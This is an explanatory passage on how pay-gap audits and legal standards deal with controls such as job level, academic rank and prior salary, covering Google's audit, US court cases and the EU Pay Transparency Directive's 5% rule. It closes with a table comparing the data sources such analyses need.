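Google's analysts examined the proposed pay for the coming year before it took effect. They grouped employees by job and level, and fitted a regression of pay on factors such as location, time in the job and performance within each group that was large enough. Where men's or women's pay differed significantly from what the model predicted, Google raised it. The company spent $9.7 million on raises for 10,677 employees. Without the raises, one large group of men, level 4 software engineers, would have received less than women at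 the same level, because managers had given the women more discretionary money.

The audit did what it should by the standard of equal pay for people at the same level, but critics replied that the problem was how Google assigned levels. Kelly Ellis, a former engineer, had sued Google in 2017 with other women, alleging that it hired her at level 3 and a man with similar experience at level 4. An audit that holds level constant compares her with other people at level 3, so it can miss this kind of difference. Google denied the allegations. In 2022, without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay $118 million to about 15,500 women and to let outside experts review how it assigns levels to new employees. Neither the settlement nor the audit proves whether the levels were fair.

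Courts face the same choice when a university or company defends a pay gap with a regression. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), women on the faculty left academic rank out of their analysis, arguing that the college had discriminated in assigning it. The college's analysis included rank, which reduced the gap. The federal appeals court accepted rank as a control because the women had not shown that discrimination had affected it. Deciding whether to control for rank therefore requires evidence about how the employer assigned it, which a salary table alone can't provide.

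Earlier pay can also reflect discrimination. Fresno County's education office in California paid Aileen Rizo, a math consultant, her previous salary plus 5%, which was less than it paid men doing the same work. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 lets employers pay men and women differently for equal work because of seniority, merit, output or "any other factor other than sex". In *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western states held that previous pay is not such a factor, because it may carry an earlier employer's discrimination into the new job. Other appeals courts have been more willing to accept previous pay as a justification.

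### The European Union's 5% rule

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, starts from the raw gap within a group of comparable jobs and makes the employer explain it. Employers with at least 100 workers must report the difference between men's and women's average pay in each category of workers. An employer has to carry out a detailed pay assessment together with the workers' representatives if three things are true:

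- The difference is at least 5% in some category.
- The employer has not justified it by objective criteria that are neutral between the sexes.
- The employer has not corrected it within six months of reporting.

Under the European rule, a category includes everyone who does the same work or work of equal value, judged by skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. A supermarket may therefore have to compare its mostly female cashiers with its mostly male warehouse staff. The American Equal Pay Act doesn't require that comparison, because it covers only equal work. Job segregation is less likely to hide a pay gap under the European rule, although the people who judge the value of the jobs can also be biased.

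Member states had until June 7, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Not all met the deadline, and the Dutch government had announced in 2025 that it was aiming for January 2027. As adopted, the directive requires employers with 150 or more workers to file their first reports by June 7, 2027, and those with 100 to 149 to do so by 2031.

A fixed threshold needs an agreed method of adjustment. The same payroll data for the Swiss public sector gave an unexplained gap of 6.4% or 3.2%, depending on the method, so the choice of method determined whether the gap exceeded 5%. These are sector-wide averages from a country outside the EU, but an employer who has to justify a gap will have similar freedom in choosing how to adjust it.

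### The data these comparisons need

| | Swiss payroll survey | CPS samples of Meara and colleagues | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Monthly, from employers | Usual hourly earnings | Above or below $50,000, often for a couple |
| Occupation | 39 groups in the private sector | At least 600 | 14 |
| Industry | 36 groups in the private sector | At least 250 | None |
| Job level | Five management positions | None | None |
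| Experience | Years with current employer | Estimated | None |
| Hours | Share of full time | Usual weekly hours | Usual weekly hours |
| Children under 18 | None | Yes | None |
| Union | Collective wage agreement | Membership | None |

Google's audit and the European reports also require each person's employer and exact job, which Adult does not record. The courts in *Ottaviani* and *Rizo* needed to know how an employer had set a rank or a starting salary, information found in personnel files.

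A correspondence experiment needs almost none of these columns because the researchers invent the applicants. It does need employers' decisions, such as replies to applications, which the Adult dataset doesn't record.
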